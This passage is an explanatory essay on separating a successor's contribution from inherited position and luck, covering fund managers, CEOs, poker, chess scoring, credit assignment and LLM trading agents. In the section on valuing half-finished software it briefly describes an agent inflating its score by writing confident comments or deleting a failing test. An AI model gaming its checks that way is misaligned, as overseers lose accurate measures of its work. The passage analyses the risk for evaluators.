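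Tracking inherited items separately has drawbacks. If the successor's score leaves out the inherited line, the successor has little reason to sell old stock for a good price and some reason to label its own mistakes as inherited. If the score includes the line, it depends on the opening value again. Old and new items can also be combined, as when a shop sells old and new goods as one bundle. Some items also take a long time to settle. An insurance contract with ten years left keeps the list open for that long, while the owner may have to decide after one year whether to keep the agent.

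## What if the handover happened because results were unusually bad or good?

Owners are more likely to change managers after a bad year, and a very bad year usually includes some bad luck that won't repeat. The next year therefore tends to look better whoever is in charge. This effect, called regression to the mean, makes almost any successor look better than they are after a failure, and makes anyone who takes over after unusually good results look worse.

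### How big the illusion can be

Suppose managers' skill varies by 1 percentage point a year and luck by 4 points. (Both figures are standard deviations, which measure the typical distance from the average.) The average manager matches the benchmark. Variances are squared standard deviations, so skill contributes 1 to the variance of a year's results and luck contributes 16. If both follow a bell curve, the best estimate of a manager's skill after one year with an active return of $x$ is

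$$\mathbb{E}[\text{skill}\mid x] = \frac{1}{1+16}\,x = \frac{x}{17}$$

A manager who finished 8 points behind the benchmark is probably about 0.5 points a year worse than average. If the owner had kept that manager, the expected result for the next year would have been 0.5 points behind, an improvement of 7.5 points. An equally skilled successor would show the same improvement and might get credit for it.

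In the portfolio example, the agent finished 1 point ahead of the index. If its predecessor had been replaced after a year 8 points behind, active return would have risen by 9 points after the handover. Active return would probably have recovered about 7.5 of those points without the handover, and luck could easily account for the other 1.5 in a single year.

A longer record helps, but slowly. With $n$ years of results, the fraction 1/17 becomes $1/(1+16/n)$. If results average 8 points behind over four years, the best estimate of skill is 1.6 points below average. The fraction reaches one half after sixteen years.

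Real funds revert in much the same way. *Fund flows, manager change and performance persistence* (Bessler, Blake and colleagues, 2018) covers 6,207 American equity funds from 1992 to 2011. In the year used for ranking, the top tenth of funds beat the bottom tenth by 1.71 points a month after adjusting for risk. The next year, the lead was 0.22. Besides luck, the lead shrinks because investors pour money into winning funds, which makes them harder to run, and because successful managers leave for better jobs. But even among funds with neither a change of manager nor the usual flow of money, the lead was only 0.34, so most of the gap closed without anyone being replaced. At losing funds, a new manager alone accounted for an improvement of just 0.03 points a month.

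Bessler and colleagues also cite a 2001 study by Khorana, in which winning funds did worse after a change of manager and losing funds did better. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern even if every new manager were exactly as good as the old one.

### What pension funds gain by switching

The successor's past results can also mislead, because owners like to hire whoever has just done well. With the numbers above, an owner who replaces a manager who was 8 points behind with one who was 8 points ahead should expect a gain of about 0.9 points, not the full 16-point difference.

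*The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors* (Goyal and Wahal, 2008) examined how 3,400 plan sponsors, the organisations behind pension funds and similar pools of money, hired and fired investment firms between 1994 and 2003. Sponsors hired firms after large positive excess returns (another name for active returns), but those firms earned no positive excess returns afterwards. LeCompte, who reviews investment research, gives figures from a 2006 draft with a slightly larger sample, in which excess returns for American shares were 12.0% before hiring and 0.7% after.

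Sponsors dismissed firms for several reasons, including poor results. The dismissed firms' later excess returns were typically indistinguishable from zero and sometimes positive. Where Goyal and Wahal could match a firing with a hiring, they compared the new firm's returns with those the old firm went on to earn, and found no difference. This comparison estimates what would have happened if the predecessor had stayed. It is unusually easy to make in finance because a dismissed firm generally keeps managing other clients' money. On average, sponsors gained nothing by switching and still had to pay for the changeover.

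A later paper, *Choosing Investment Managers* (Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz, 2023), compares the new firms with others the sponsor could have picked. It covers 5,245 hiring decisions by 1,336 American sponsors from 2002 to 2017. The alternatives for each decision were the other firms that offered the same kind of product in the same year. The chosen firms had beaten the alternatives by 3.71% over the three years before hiring, but trailed them by 0.93% over the next three years. Public pension plans accounted for that shortfall, and other sponsors' choices did about as well as the alternatives.

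Sponsors chose firms based on personal connections as well as past results. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of past performance raised a firm's chance of being hired by about 29%, and a personal connection with the sponsor raised it by about 18%. The connections didn't lead to better returns.

### Selling what the predecessor wouldn't

It doesn't follow that a change of manager never helps. A newcomer may do something useful simply because the old decisions were someone else's.

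Jin and Scherbina (2011), in *Inheriting Losers*, studied what new mutual fund managers did with inherited shares, sorting shares into ten groups by recent return. The new managers sold the worst group at higher rates than any other, and more so when they came from outside the firm. FinanceProfessorBlog's *Change is Good or the Disposition Effect Among Mutual Fund Managers* (2005) reports from an early draft that, in the quarter after a new manager took over, the median sale of a share in the worst group was the entire holding, compared with 16.75% of the holding for managers who had stayed in their jobs.

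When a share falls, it is often because of bad news, and managers everywhere may be selling it. If new managers sold 60% of such a holding while other managers sold 55% of theirs, little of the selling could be attributed to being new. Jin and Scherbina therefore adjusted for trades in the same shares at the same time by managers who had stayed. The remaining difference is selling associated with being new, since news about a share affects both groups. The adjustment can't remove every difference between the funds. A fund that has just lost its manager may also be losing clients and need cash, although the pattern held regardless of the fund characteristics that Jin and Scherbina examined.

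The paper offers two explanations for why the old managers held on to losing investments. They may have fallen for the sunk-cost fallacy, letting money already lost affect a decision about the future. Or they may have avoided selling at a loss because it would mean admitting a mistake, which might damage their careers. The trades alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Either way, Jin and Scherbina found evidence that selling the losers improved the funds' results. In *With Investing, Don't Fall In Love With Your Losers* (RealClearMarkets, 2014), Scherbina explained that shares that have done badly for six to twelve months tend to keep doing badly for up to a year. Scherbina also pointed out that shares make a cleaner test than company projects, because when a new chief executive scraps a project, the previous one may have known something good about it that the successor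 doesn't.

So a successor can do better than the predecessor would have by staying, but no better than other successors, who would have sold the same shares. An owner should count that gain when deciding whether to change managers, but not when choosing between successors.

### How much of a company's result comes from its chief executive?

Researchers have tried for more than forty years to estimate leaders' share of company results. The standard method uses many companies' yearly return on assets, which is profit as a percentage of what the company owns. The researcher first estimates how much of the variation is associated with the calendar year, then with the industry, then with the company. The researcher then attributes any remaining differences between chief executives' years at the same company to the chief executives. Estimates of their share are often near 15%.

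Fitza argued in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects* (2014) that much of the apparent effect of chief executives on company results is chance. Fitza replaced every company's results with random numbers and ran the same analysis. Chief executives could not have affected these numbers, yet the analysis still attributed 13.3% of the variation to them, compared with 17.7% in the real data. After allowing for the margin of error, Fitza concluded that as little as 3.9% was clearly distinguishable from chance.

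The 13.3% isn't mysterious. Most chief executives serve for only a few years, and the average of a few random numbers is rarely zero. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, used a similar sample of 20,348 yearly results from 1,399 companies and 3,627 chief executives. Once every company has its own average, giving every chief executive one too adds 2,228 adjustable numbers. In pure noise, each of them accounts for about 1/20,348 of the variation, so together they account for about 11%. That is what Quigley and Graffin got from random data. (Fitza's figure was higher because that sample included people who served a single year.)

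They replied that adjusted R-squared, the standard correction for adjustable numbers, removes the problem. After this correction, the chief executives' share was 13.0% in the real data and zero in the random data. A multilevel model, which accounts for executives being grouped within companies and companies within industries, gave 21.8% for the real data and 0.1% for the random data.

This answers the 2014 argument well, but Fitza's random numbers were independent from one year to the next, and luck often lasts longer than a year. Quigley and Graffin accept that a new chief executive can benefit from a product developed under the last one or, like Mary Barra at General Motors, inherit a recall. They expect such events to cancel out over many executives. That works for an average, but the chief executives' share measures spread. Luck that lasts a whole tenure and is unrelated to ability makes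 tenures differ more, which inflates the estimate. In *How much do CEOs really matter?*, Fitza (2017) argued that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the chief executive effect is almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method one uses.

Quigley and Graffin also leave open how much of the results in a chief executive's first years is due to the predecessor. Even if the true share were exactly 21.8%, it would describe differences across thousands of tenures, so it couldn't show how much one successor contributed.

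### Deaths and illness as accidental handovers

Studying handovers caused by a leader's death helps avoid the selection problem, because deaths mostly don't depend on recent results. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) examined 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. Ordinary changes of leader would have been misleading, since voters tend to re-elect governments in booms and coups are rarer when growth is high. Jones and Olken compared average economic growth in the five years before each death with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

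After a leader's death, growth didn't change on average, but individual changes in both directions were larger than usual, with a variance about 31% above normal. From this, Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation better raises annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points. When they pretended that each death had happened five or six years earlier, the unusual changes disappeared, as they should if the deaths caused them. The effect was strong under autocrats and undetectable in democracies, though Easterly and Pennings later found that individual autocrats were no more likely than democratic leaders to have a statistically significant effect.

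Losing a chief executive also has a small average effect on companies but a wide spread of effects. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, studied 449 deaths of American chief executives, 152 of them sudden. Around a sudden death, the share price fell by about 1% on average, which is indistinguishable from zero. But it fell by at least 13% in a tenth of cases and rose by at least 11% in another tenth, so someone who looked only at the average would have wrongly concluded that chief executives hardly matter. Prices tended to fall when the executive was under 59 and to rise when the executive was over 65. These first reactions also predicted how company profits would change.

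Slow deaths are harder to use as evidence because the company may miss opportunities during the illness, and a sick executive's decision to stay on may reflect how well the board does its job.

An executive's temporary absence through illness can be informative. In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) matched hospital records to 12,753 Danish companies and found that a ten-day hospital stay by the chief executive cut operating profitability by about 0.5 percentage points. Stress from a failing business could put someone in hospital, so they repeated the analysis using only diagnoses that medical research doesn't link to stress. They also repeated it using only the deadliest diseases, because people are unlikely to postpone treatment for those until a quiet period. The result held both times. It measures what a company loses while its leader is away, not the effect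 of replacing that leader.

### Difference-in-differences

Most evaluators can't study a handover that happened by accident, but they can compare the operation that changed hands with similar ones that didn't. Here are the yearly profits of three shops. The first shop's owner dismissed its manager after the bad third year and put an agent in charge.

| Year | The agent's shop | Shop X | Shop Y | Average of X and Y |
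|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| 2 | 52 | 44 | 60 | 52 |
| 3 | 44 | 48 | 60 | 54 |
| 4 (agent in charge) | 61 | 52 | 64 | 58 |

Profit rose by 17 after the handover. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change at the comparison shops over the same period:

$$(61 - 44) - (58 - 54) = 13$$

This removes any fixed difference between the shops and the effect of any event that adds the same amount to each shop's profit. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the handover the first shop's profit would also have risen by 4, to 48.

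That is plausible if the cause of the bad year was permanent, such as the loss of a big customer. But if the cause was temporary, such as the street outside being closed for repairs in year 3, the shop would have recovered to about 58 under its old manager, and the agent contributed 3. Economists call such a fall Ashenfelter's dip, after a study of people whose earnings had dropped shortly before they joined a training programme.

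The usual check is whether the shops moved together before the handover. They moved together exactly in years 1 and 2, but that doesn't show whether the dip in year 3 would have lasted, which is what matters here. Using year 2 as the base year gives an estimate of (61 − 52) − (58 − 52), or 3. The choice of base year is therefore an assumption about whether the dip would have lasted.

One could look at shops that had an equally bad year but kept their managers, to see how quickly such dips pass. Those shops should also have the same normal profit as this one. A shop that usually earns 70 and fell to 44 will probably recover more than this one, which would make the agent look bad by comparison.

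### Synthetic control

X and Y happen to make a good comparison in equal parts. Synthetic control is a method for finding such a blend when the right mix isn't obvious:

1. Collect operations that kept their managers. Researchers call them donors.
2. Give each donor $j$ a weight $w_j$ of zero or more, with the weights adding up to 1.
3. Choose the weights that make the blend track the first shop most closely before the handover, by minimising $\sum_t \big(Y_t - \sum_j w_j Y_{j,t}\big)^2$ over the earlier years.
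4. Keep those weights afterwards. The gap between the shop and the blend is the estimated contribution.
5. Repeat the exercise for each donor as if it had changed hands. If donors that kept their managers often show gaps of 5, a gap of 3 is nothing special.

The weights are a half each when fitted to years 1 and 2. The blend earns 58 in year 4, so the agent's contribution is 3. If the evaluator includes year 3 in the fit, the weight on X rises to 0.65, the blend earns 56.2 and the contribution becomes 4.8.

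This assumes that a blend that tracked the shop in the past would have kept tracking it. Two years are far too few to support that assumption, and a project that changes hands after a few months may not have much more data. A failing operation may also do worse than every donor, as this shop did in year 3, and then no blend can match it. A large pool of donors might include one that happened to have a bad year at the same time, which would make the fit look excellent by coincidence.

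If the dip was permanent, a blend fitted to the years before it understates the agent's contribution, which is the opposite of the error a bounce-back causes. The shop would have earned 48 without the agent, so the agent's true contribution is 13, but the method gives 3.

Neither method can separate the agent's effect from the effect of anything else that changed at the handover, such as the new tools Anthropic gave Claudius. The donors must also be unaffected by the agent. If the agent draws customers away from X, its own profit rises while the comparison falls, so the estimate counts the same customers twice. A manager who knows they will be dismissed may also stop restocking, which lowers the starting point.

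### Bringing in an agent to rescue a project

With software, an evaluator can often run the predecessor again. Suppose a coding agent succeeds 90% of the time on easy tasks and 30% of the time on hard ones, and a company has equal numbers of each. The agent fails on 40% of all tasks, and seven eighths of the failures are hard ones. If it simply tried every failed task again from a clean start, it would succeed on

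$$\tfrac{1}{8}\times 90\% + \tfrac{7}{8}\times 30\% = 37.5\%$$

If a successor completes 40% of the tasks its predecessor failed, that is almost no evidence that it is the better agent if the predecessor would have completed about as many on a second attempt. If the successor has to continue from the half-finished work, the predecessor's second attempt should start there too.

The evaluator could also hand the project to a fresh copy of the predecessor, with the same model and tools but no memory of the earlier attempt. If the copy does as well as the new agent, the project needed a newcomer, much as the funds in Jin and Scherbina's study did, and the new agent deserves no special credit. This test would also help show whether AI agents cling to their own failing approaches as fund managers do. An agent's record of earlier attempts might steer it back to the same idea, even though it has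 no career to protect in the ordinary sense.

When rerunning isn't possible, the reason for the handover matters a great deal. If the date was set in advance, for instance because a supplier is retiring the old model, the handover doesn't depend on recent results, so a before-and-after comparison is less biased. Switching every task at the same fixed step still creates a selection problem, since tasks that end before the switch drop out. An owner with many projects can write down a rule, such as replacing the agent whenever a project falls ten days behind schedule. Projects nine and eleven days behind are probably much alike, so comparing those just on either side of the threshold gives a fairer estimate than comparing all the rescued projects with all the others. However, the estimate only applies to projects near the threshold, and the owner most wants to know whether a rescue works for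 the worst failures, which are far from it.

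## Can credit be given decision by decision?

An owner with one project and one successor can't use comparisons with other funds, other shops or repeated runs, but may still have a record of what the successor decided and when. If the evaluator scores each decision relative to the successor's position at the time, the inheritance doesn't affect the score, because that position was the same whichever option the successor chose.

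### Scoring a chess move

Chess players routinely assess a game move by move. A chess engine is a program that plays better than any human, and it values each position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. If the value for the player is −600 before a move and −650 after it, the move lost 50 centipawns. Someone who takes over a teammate's game at −600 and plays perfectly may still lose, but by this measure they made no mistakes. Guid and Bratko's *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* describes their 2006 comparison of world champions from different eras, which measured how far the champions' moves deviated from an engine's. Regan and Haworth's *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011) derives ratings from the quality of moves, partly because a player's results also depend on luck when opponents blunder.

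Centipawns are an awkward unit, since losing 300 of them ruins an equal game but hardly matters in one that is already won. The chess website Lichess converts a value of $c$ centipawns into a chance of winning, with a formula based on real games:

$$\text{chance of winning} = \frac{100\%}{1+e^{-0.00368\,c}}$$

A move that lowers the engine's value from 0 to −300 cuts the chance of winning from 50% to 25%, while a move that lowers it from +900 to +600 cuts the chance only from 96% to 90%. The best possible score for a move is zero, because the engine's value already assumes the best move will be played, so no move can raise the chance.

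The inherited position doesn't cancel out completely, though. *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) studied about 700,000 tournament moves and found that people's average error, in centipawns, grew with the size of either side's advantage, and grew faster for the side that was behind. In very bad positions, measured error can shrink instead. *Ailed* (2026), which describes a chess program with simulated moods, reports that measured losses fall towards zero near the bottom of the engine's scale, and warns that this only looks like better play.

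Part of the trouble is that the engine compares each move with nearly perfect play. Almost everybody falls short of that in a difficult position, so a successor who inherits one will look worse than an equally good player who inherits an easy one. Comparing each move with an ordinary player's should remove more of this difference, because an ordinary player would also make mistakes in the difficult position.

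### From single decisions to the whole contribution

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, has a precise version of this idea for any reference policy. It uses three quantities:

- $V(s)$, the value of a position, is the expected final outcome if the reference policy runs things from $s$ onwards.
- $Q(s,a)$ is the expected final outcome if somebody takes action $a$ in $s$ and the reference policy makes every later decision.
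- $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is the advantage of the action, or how much better it is than letting the reference policy decide.

Suppose the successor starts from $s_0$ and makes $T$ decisions. The performance difference lemma states that

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(\text{successor}, s_0)] - V(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The left side is the successor's expected contribution. The right side is the sum of the advantages of the successor's decisions in the positions it actually reaches.

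Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, credits the result to Kakade and Langford (2002), whose paper is *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. The proof hands over one decision at a time:

1. Let the successor make the first decision and the reference policy all the rest. The expected outcome changes by the average advantage of that first decision.
2. Let the successor make the first two. The outcome changes again, by the average advantage of the second decision in whatever position the first one led to.
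3. Continue until the successor makes every decision. The changes add up to the whole gap between the two policies.

The lemma is about averages, so it doesn't say how much of one particular result was luck.

### Skill and luck in one run

*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) treats chance as a second player, "nature", that moves after each of the agent's decisions. In one example, two people pick lottery numbers and one of them wins. Both choices were equally good, so the difference between the results comes entirely from nature's move.

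Nature's moves get scores too. If the agent takes action $a_t$ in $s_t$ and the next position turns out to be $s_{t+1}$, the luck in that step is $B_t = V(s_{t+1}) - Q(s_t,a_t)$. For a run with final outcome $Y$,

$$Y = \underbrace{V(s_0)}_{\text{starting value}} + \underbrace{\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{skill}} + \underbrace{\sum_t B_t}_{\text{luck}}$$

(Pan and Schölkopf also discount later rewards, which is unnecessary when there is only a single final outcome.) Each luck term averages zero, so averaging both sides gives the lemma again.

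Suppose an agent takes over a shop with two seasons left on its lease. The reference policy is an ordinary manager, who would finish with an expected profit of 60. The agent begins by ordering a large stock of umbrellas. If the ordinary manager took over after that order, the shop would finish with a profit of 90 after a wet season or 40 after a dry one, and the two are equally likely. The season is dry. The ordinary manager would now sell the leftover umbrellas to a wholesaler and finish with 40. The agent instead holds a sale, which is equally likely to bring the final profit to 56 or 36. The shop finishes with 56.

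| Event | Expected final profit afterwards | Skill | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes over | 60 | | |
| It orders umbrellas | 65 | +5 | |
| The season is dry | 40 | | −25 |
| It holds a sale | 46 | +6 | |
| The sale goes well | 56 | | +10 |
| Total | | +11 | −15 |

The agent finished 4 below the reference, but it made two good decisions and had bad luck.

To check the lemma, suppose that after a wet season the agent would have done what the ordinary manager does. Its expected profit is then the average of 90 and 46, or 68, which is 8 more than the reference. The advantages also sum to 8 on average, because the umbrella order is always worth 5 and the sale is worth 6 half the time.

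This decomposition defines "luck" generously. If the ordinary manager's usual order would have earned 70 in a wet season and 50 in a dry one, the dry weather would have cost that manager 10. It cost the agent 25 because the agent had bet on rain. The decomposition counts all 25 as luck because the bet was good on average. An owner who couldn't survive a profit of 40 would need a value function that gives more weight to losses.

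### Taking luck out of poker

Poker researchers need to separate skill from luck because luck can hide a large difference in skill for a very long time. In one match, four professionals played 80,000 hands against a program called Claudico over seven days. Claudico lost by a margin that professionals consider huge, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), who report the match in *AIVAT*, developed a method that corrects the result of each hand for luck. It needs the strategy of at least one player, which is available when that player is a program:

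1. Start with the chips the player actually won or lost.
2. For each card dealt, estimate the value of the position after that card and the average value over all the cards that could have come. Subtract the difference.
3. Do the same for the program's own random choices. Good poker players have to vary their play unpredictably, and a bluff that happens to come at the right moment is luck too.
4. Average over the other private cards the program might have held, weighted by how likely it was to have played them the same way. The opponent couldn't see those cards and so would have acted identically.

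In a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the method cut the standard deviation of a hand's result from about 26 chips to 8. The number of hands needed for a given certainty depends on the square of the standard deviation, so it fell by a factor of more than ten. Correcting for the cards alone reduced the standard deviation by only 18%. The full method did about as well when the program faced a much stronger opponent. A later program, Pluribus, lost chips overall in an experiment against five humans at a time, but the corrected results showed that it was superhuman, according to Kim and Sandholm (2026) in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*.

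The value estimates in steps 2 and 3 can be crude. If the evaluator knows the true odds, each correction averages zero whatever the estimates are, so poor estimates leave more noise in the result but don't favour anybody.

An evaluator with a poor value function can get the agent's average right and still credit the wrong decision. Suppose the shop's evaluator values the shop after a dry season at 50 instead of 40. The umbrella order then scores +10 instead of +5, and the sale scores −4 instead of +6. The total is 6 instead of 11 for a dry season and 10 instead of 5 for a wet one, so the average over both kinds of season is still 8.

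Even the average is safe only if the evaluator fixes the value function before seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm fitted value functions to the same Pluribus hands they were evaluating, and one function made every player appear to win more than 2 big blinds per hand (a big blind is a standard forced bet). Poker players regard 0.1 as immense, and the players can't all have won, since one player's gain is another's loss. With other value functions, they could "prove" from the same hands that each player had both won and lost, at extreme levels of statistical significance.

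### Judging a sale by what else the manager could have sold

Nobody knows the odds in a stock market the way a poker researcher knows the odds of a card. But an evaluator can compare each trade with another trade the manager could have made that day, and average the differences over enough trades that luck has little effect on the result.

Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues (2021) evaluated trades individually in *Selling Fast and Buying Slow*. They had daily holdings and trades for 783 institutional portfolios, worth $573 million on average, from 2000 to early 2016. Most were concentrated portfolios that a professional ran for a single client, such as a pension fund. The data included 2.4 million purchases and 2 million sales. They compared each sale with raising the same cash by selling another holding chosen at random, and each purchase with buying more of a randomly chosen existing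 holding.

After adjustment for exposure to the market and common investment styles, these experienced managers' purchases beat their random alternative by nearly 1.2 percentage points over the following year. Their sales did 0.8 points worse than randomly chosen sales would have.

A different adjustment, which matched shares by size, price-to-book ratio and past return, reduced the buying gain to about 0.55 points and the selling loss to about 0.5, so the exact size of each is uncertain, but the contrast remained. The managers still seem to have been capable of selling well, because their sales on days when the company announced its earnings beat the random alternative and did over 1.5 points a year better than their other sales. Akepanidtaworn and colleagues think that managers put most of their attention into buying and treat selling largely as a way to raise cash, and that an earnings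 announcement makes them look again at a share they already own.

In the portfolio example, the agent sold 30 of A and bought 30 of C. B is the only holding it didn't trade, so B is the alternative for both decisions. A gained 20% and B lost 10%, so selling A instead of B cost 30 percentage points on 30, or 9. C gained 10%, so buying C instead of more B earned 20 percentage points on 30, or 6. The two scores add up to −3 because B's return cancels out. The comparison with the frozen portfolio gave only this total. Judging by the separate scores, the purchase seems reasonable, but the agent seems to have sold the wrong holding to fund it.

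With the index's 4% as the alternative, the sale would have cost 4.8 and the purchase earned 1.8. The total is again −3, but the split is different, and for a sale the index is the worse reference. The agent couldn't have sold the index, because it didn't own it. If B had gained 12% instead of losing 10%, selling B would have been the best sale available, and against the index it would still have looked like an 8-point mistake. A successor to a brilliant stock-picker would look bad at selling whatever it sold, and a successor to a hopeless one would look clever. A random holding rises and falls with the inheritance, which makes it fairer to both. It is a low bar, though, and an owner who pays a manager presumably wants more than better-than-random sales. (The same kind of test can help with AI traders, whose returns are often hard to tell from those of random choices.)

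### What is half a program worth?

Chess engines can score a position and market prices can value a portfolio, but there is no agreed way to value half-finished software. The share of hidden tests passed is a poor substitute, since inherited code can pass nearly all of them and still fail the task.

An evaluator could estimate $V$ directly by saving a copy of the project before and after a decision, letting the reference agent finish each copy many times, and counting the successes. But if the reference agent succeeds about half the time, the evaluator needs around 800 runs from each copy before a 5-percentage-point advantage is twice its standard error, and an agent may make hundreds of decisions. Valuing the project at a few checkpoints and scoring the work between them as a block would take fewer runs. The estimate also depends on the reference agent's abilities, so a redesign it can't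 understand will get a low value even if the successor would have used it well.

Some decisions take months to show their effects. Looking only one month ahead, Akepanidtaworn and colleagues could not distinguish the managers' sales from random ones. The shortfall against random sales was 0.2 points after three months and 0.5 after six, and it eventually reached 0.8. Nobody has the perfect value function that would have counted these later losses on the day of the sale. In software, an agent might spend a week untangling an inherited module without making any more tests pass, and the benefit would come months later when somebody adds a feature.

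Credit for individual decisions can mislead when those decisions belong to one plan, even if the project's value is estimated correctly at each step. Regan and Haworth's model treats a player's moves as independent, although, as they acknowledge, consecutive moves often belong to one plan. Suppose an agent starts transferring a company's records to a new database. The reference agent would abandon the half-finished transfer and clean up, so the project's value falls by 4. Finishing the transfer then raises it by 10. An agent that does both gets +6, which is correct. If a successor takes over partway through, the predecessor gets −4 for starting a worthwhile transfer and the successor gets +10 for finishing it.

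An agent scored on estimated values may also learn to raise the estimates instead of improving the outcome. Burch and colleagues wanted an unbiased method partly so that players couldn't improve their scores by adapting their play to it. Their method prevents this because it starts from the chips actually won. A running valuation of code doesn't start from an actual result. If a language model values the project by reading it, confident comments may raise the score. If the project's own test suite sets the value, deleting a failing test certainly will. Running the hidden tests at the end reveals the inflation, but a new agent may have taken over by then. The predecessor then keeps the credit and the correction appears in the successor's record, as happens with a late-reported loss in a fund.

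Decisions also interact. Suppose a predecessor changes a function that nothing in the project uses yet, so it returns prices in cents. The successor then adds an invoice page that treats those prices as dollars. Each change is harmless without the other, but the score for the second change includes the whole failure, and after a handover that change is always the successor's. This is defensible if the successor could have checked the units, but rather harsh if the predecessor's notes said dollars.

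For the same reason, an owner can't safely test a candidate by going through the predecessor's log and asking at each point what the candidate would have done. Kakade and Langford call the average from such a test the "policy advantage". It is taken over the situations the old policy reached, but the lemma uses the situations the new policy will reach. They proved that a positive policy advantage guarantees an improvement if the new policy takes over a small enough fraction of the decisions. After a handover, the new policy makes every decision, and the result can be much worse than before even if the policy advantage was positive.

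## How much of an AI trading agent's return is its own?

An agent that owns shares in a rising market makes money whether or not it chose them well. Returns-based attribution uses a factor regression to separate the market's contribution from that of the agent's choices, by comparing the portfolio's daily returns with those of a few standard portfolios, called factors.

### How a factor regression works

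The evaluator takes the portfolio's return above the riskless rate on each day $t$ and fits

$$r_t - r_{f,t} = \alpha + \beta_1\,\text{market}_t + \beta_2\,\text{size}_t + \beta_3\,\text{growth}_t + \beta_4\,\text{momentum}_t + \varepsilon_t$$

The market factor is the return of a broad share index minus the riskless rate. Size is the return of small companies minus the index's return, growth is the return of the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 minus the index's return, and momentum is the return of recent winners minus the return of recent losers. Each $\beta$ is the exposure to one factor, $\varepsilon_t$ is the day's noise, and alpha is the average return the factors don't explain. An alpha usually counts as significant if it is at least twice its standard error (a t-statistic of at least 2).

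Suppose the market is the only factor in the portfolio example. As before, A moves one for one with the market and C moves twice as much. If B also moves one for one, the agent's market exposure after the swap is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.6, or 1.3. The index beat the riskless account by 3 points, so this exposure accounts for 1.3 times 3, or 3.9 points, of the agent's return above the riskless account. The agent beat that account by 4 points, which leaves an alpha of 0.1 points.

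### Ninety-one runs and no significant alpha

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, fitted this regression to 91 runs of six language models. Each run started with $100,000 in cash and could hold up to ten stocks from a list of 56 large American companies. After every fifth trading day, the model received prices, indicators and up to three headlines per stock, and returned its orders. The simulator filled them at the next morning's opening price and included trading costs. The prompt did not tell the model what trading style to use.

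| Period | Index fund | Models' average returns | Trend-following rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, crash and rebound | +17.2% | +0.9% to +25.4% | +67.4% |
| 2022, falling market | −18.6% | −8.4% to +1.4% | −5.9% |
| 2026, to 11 November | +12.1% | −0.6% to +8.1% | +19.0% |

All six models beat the index fund in 2022, but on average they had only 44% of their money in shares that year. A portfolio that is half cash loses about half as much as the fund when shares fall, so the models' smaller losses may not reflect skill.

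None of the 91 alphas was significant, and the largest t-statistic was 1.79. This is only weak evidence that the agents lacked skill, because a single run's alpha typically had a standard error of 7.2% a year, so an agent needed an alpha of about 14% a year to be significant. The average alpha over all the runs, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to +0.1%. This suggests that the typical agent had little or no skill.

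In the median run, exposures accounted for 78% of the return. This share ignores whether each part of the return was positive or negative, so if exposures added 7 points and alpha subtracted 2, the exposures' share would be 7/9, or 78%. Exposures also explained about two thirds of the daily variation in the median run's return.

A regression with fixed exposures can't represent how much the agents' shareholdings changed in 2020. They had 69% of their money in shares at the February peak, 14% at the March low and only 42% at the end of June. Some of the cost of selling low and buying back late may therefore have ended up in alpha, so the negative average alpha might reflect bad timing as well as bad picks.

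Wang's other test measured stock picking directly by replacing the stock traded in each of 9,101 purchases and sales with a random one from the same sector, 1,000 times over. On average, a run's real decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of these random versions, compared with the 50th expected without skill. Seven runs ranked above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th, while chance alone would put four or five at each end.

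The shares the agents sold beat the index by 0.32% over the next five days. I think this is weak evidence that the agents sell poorly, as professional managers do, because the list contains companies that are large today and nearly all of them beat the index. Twenty days after the trades, the shares the agents had bought were 1.01% ahead of the index and the ones they had sold were 0.94% ahead.

The six models ranged from a small open-weight one to mid-size commercial ones, and three ran with only one random seed per period. Stronger models, or agents with their own information, could do better.

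### Memory and misdated news

The models may have read about 2020 and 2022 in training, so Wang ran the periods both with real names and "blind", with aliases for companies and day numbers for dates. In 43 matched pairs, the named run returned 1.3 points more on average, but its market exposure was also 0.21 higher, and it was no more likely to have a significant alpha. Knowing the names seems mainly to have made the models invest more.

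The models had memorized past share moves, however. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, given no data, guessed how individual shares had moved over 20-day windows of 2022, and its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves (1 is a perfect ordering). The correlation was 0.25 for moves after its training cutoff. Yet its forecasts were no better when it was given the shares' names.

Memory had more effect in a follow-up, Wang's (2026) *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, which had agents trade before 598 earnings announcements. None of them beat simply buying before every announcement. An agent built on a Gemini model gained 0.326% per announcement when it saw the company's name and the announcement fell before the model's training cutoff. After the cutoff, it lost 0.255% per announcement. An owner who tests candidate successors on old data with real company names may therefore choose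 the one that memorized the most about that period.

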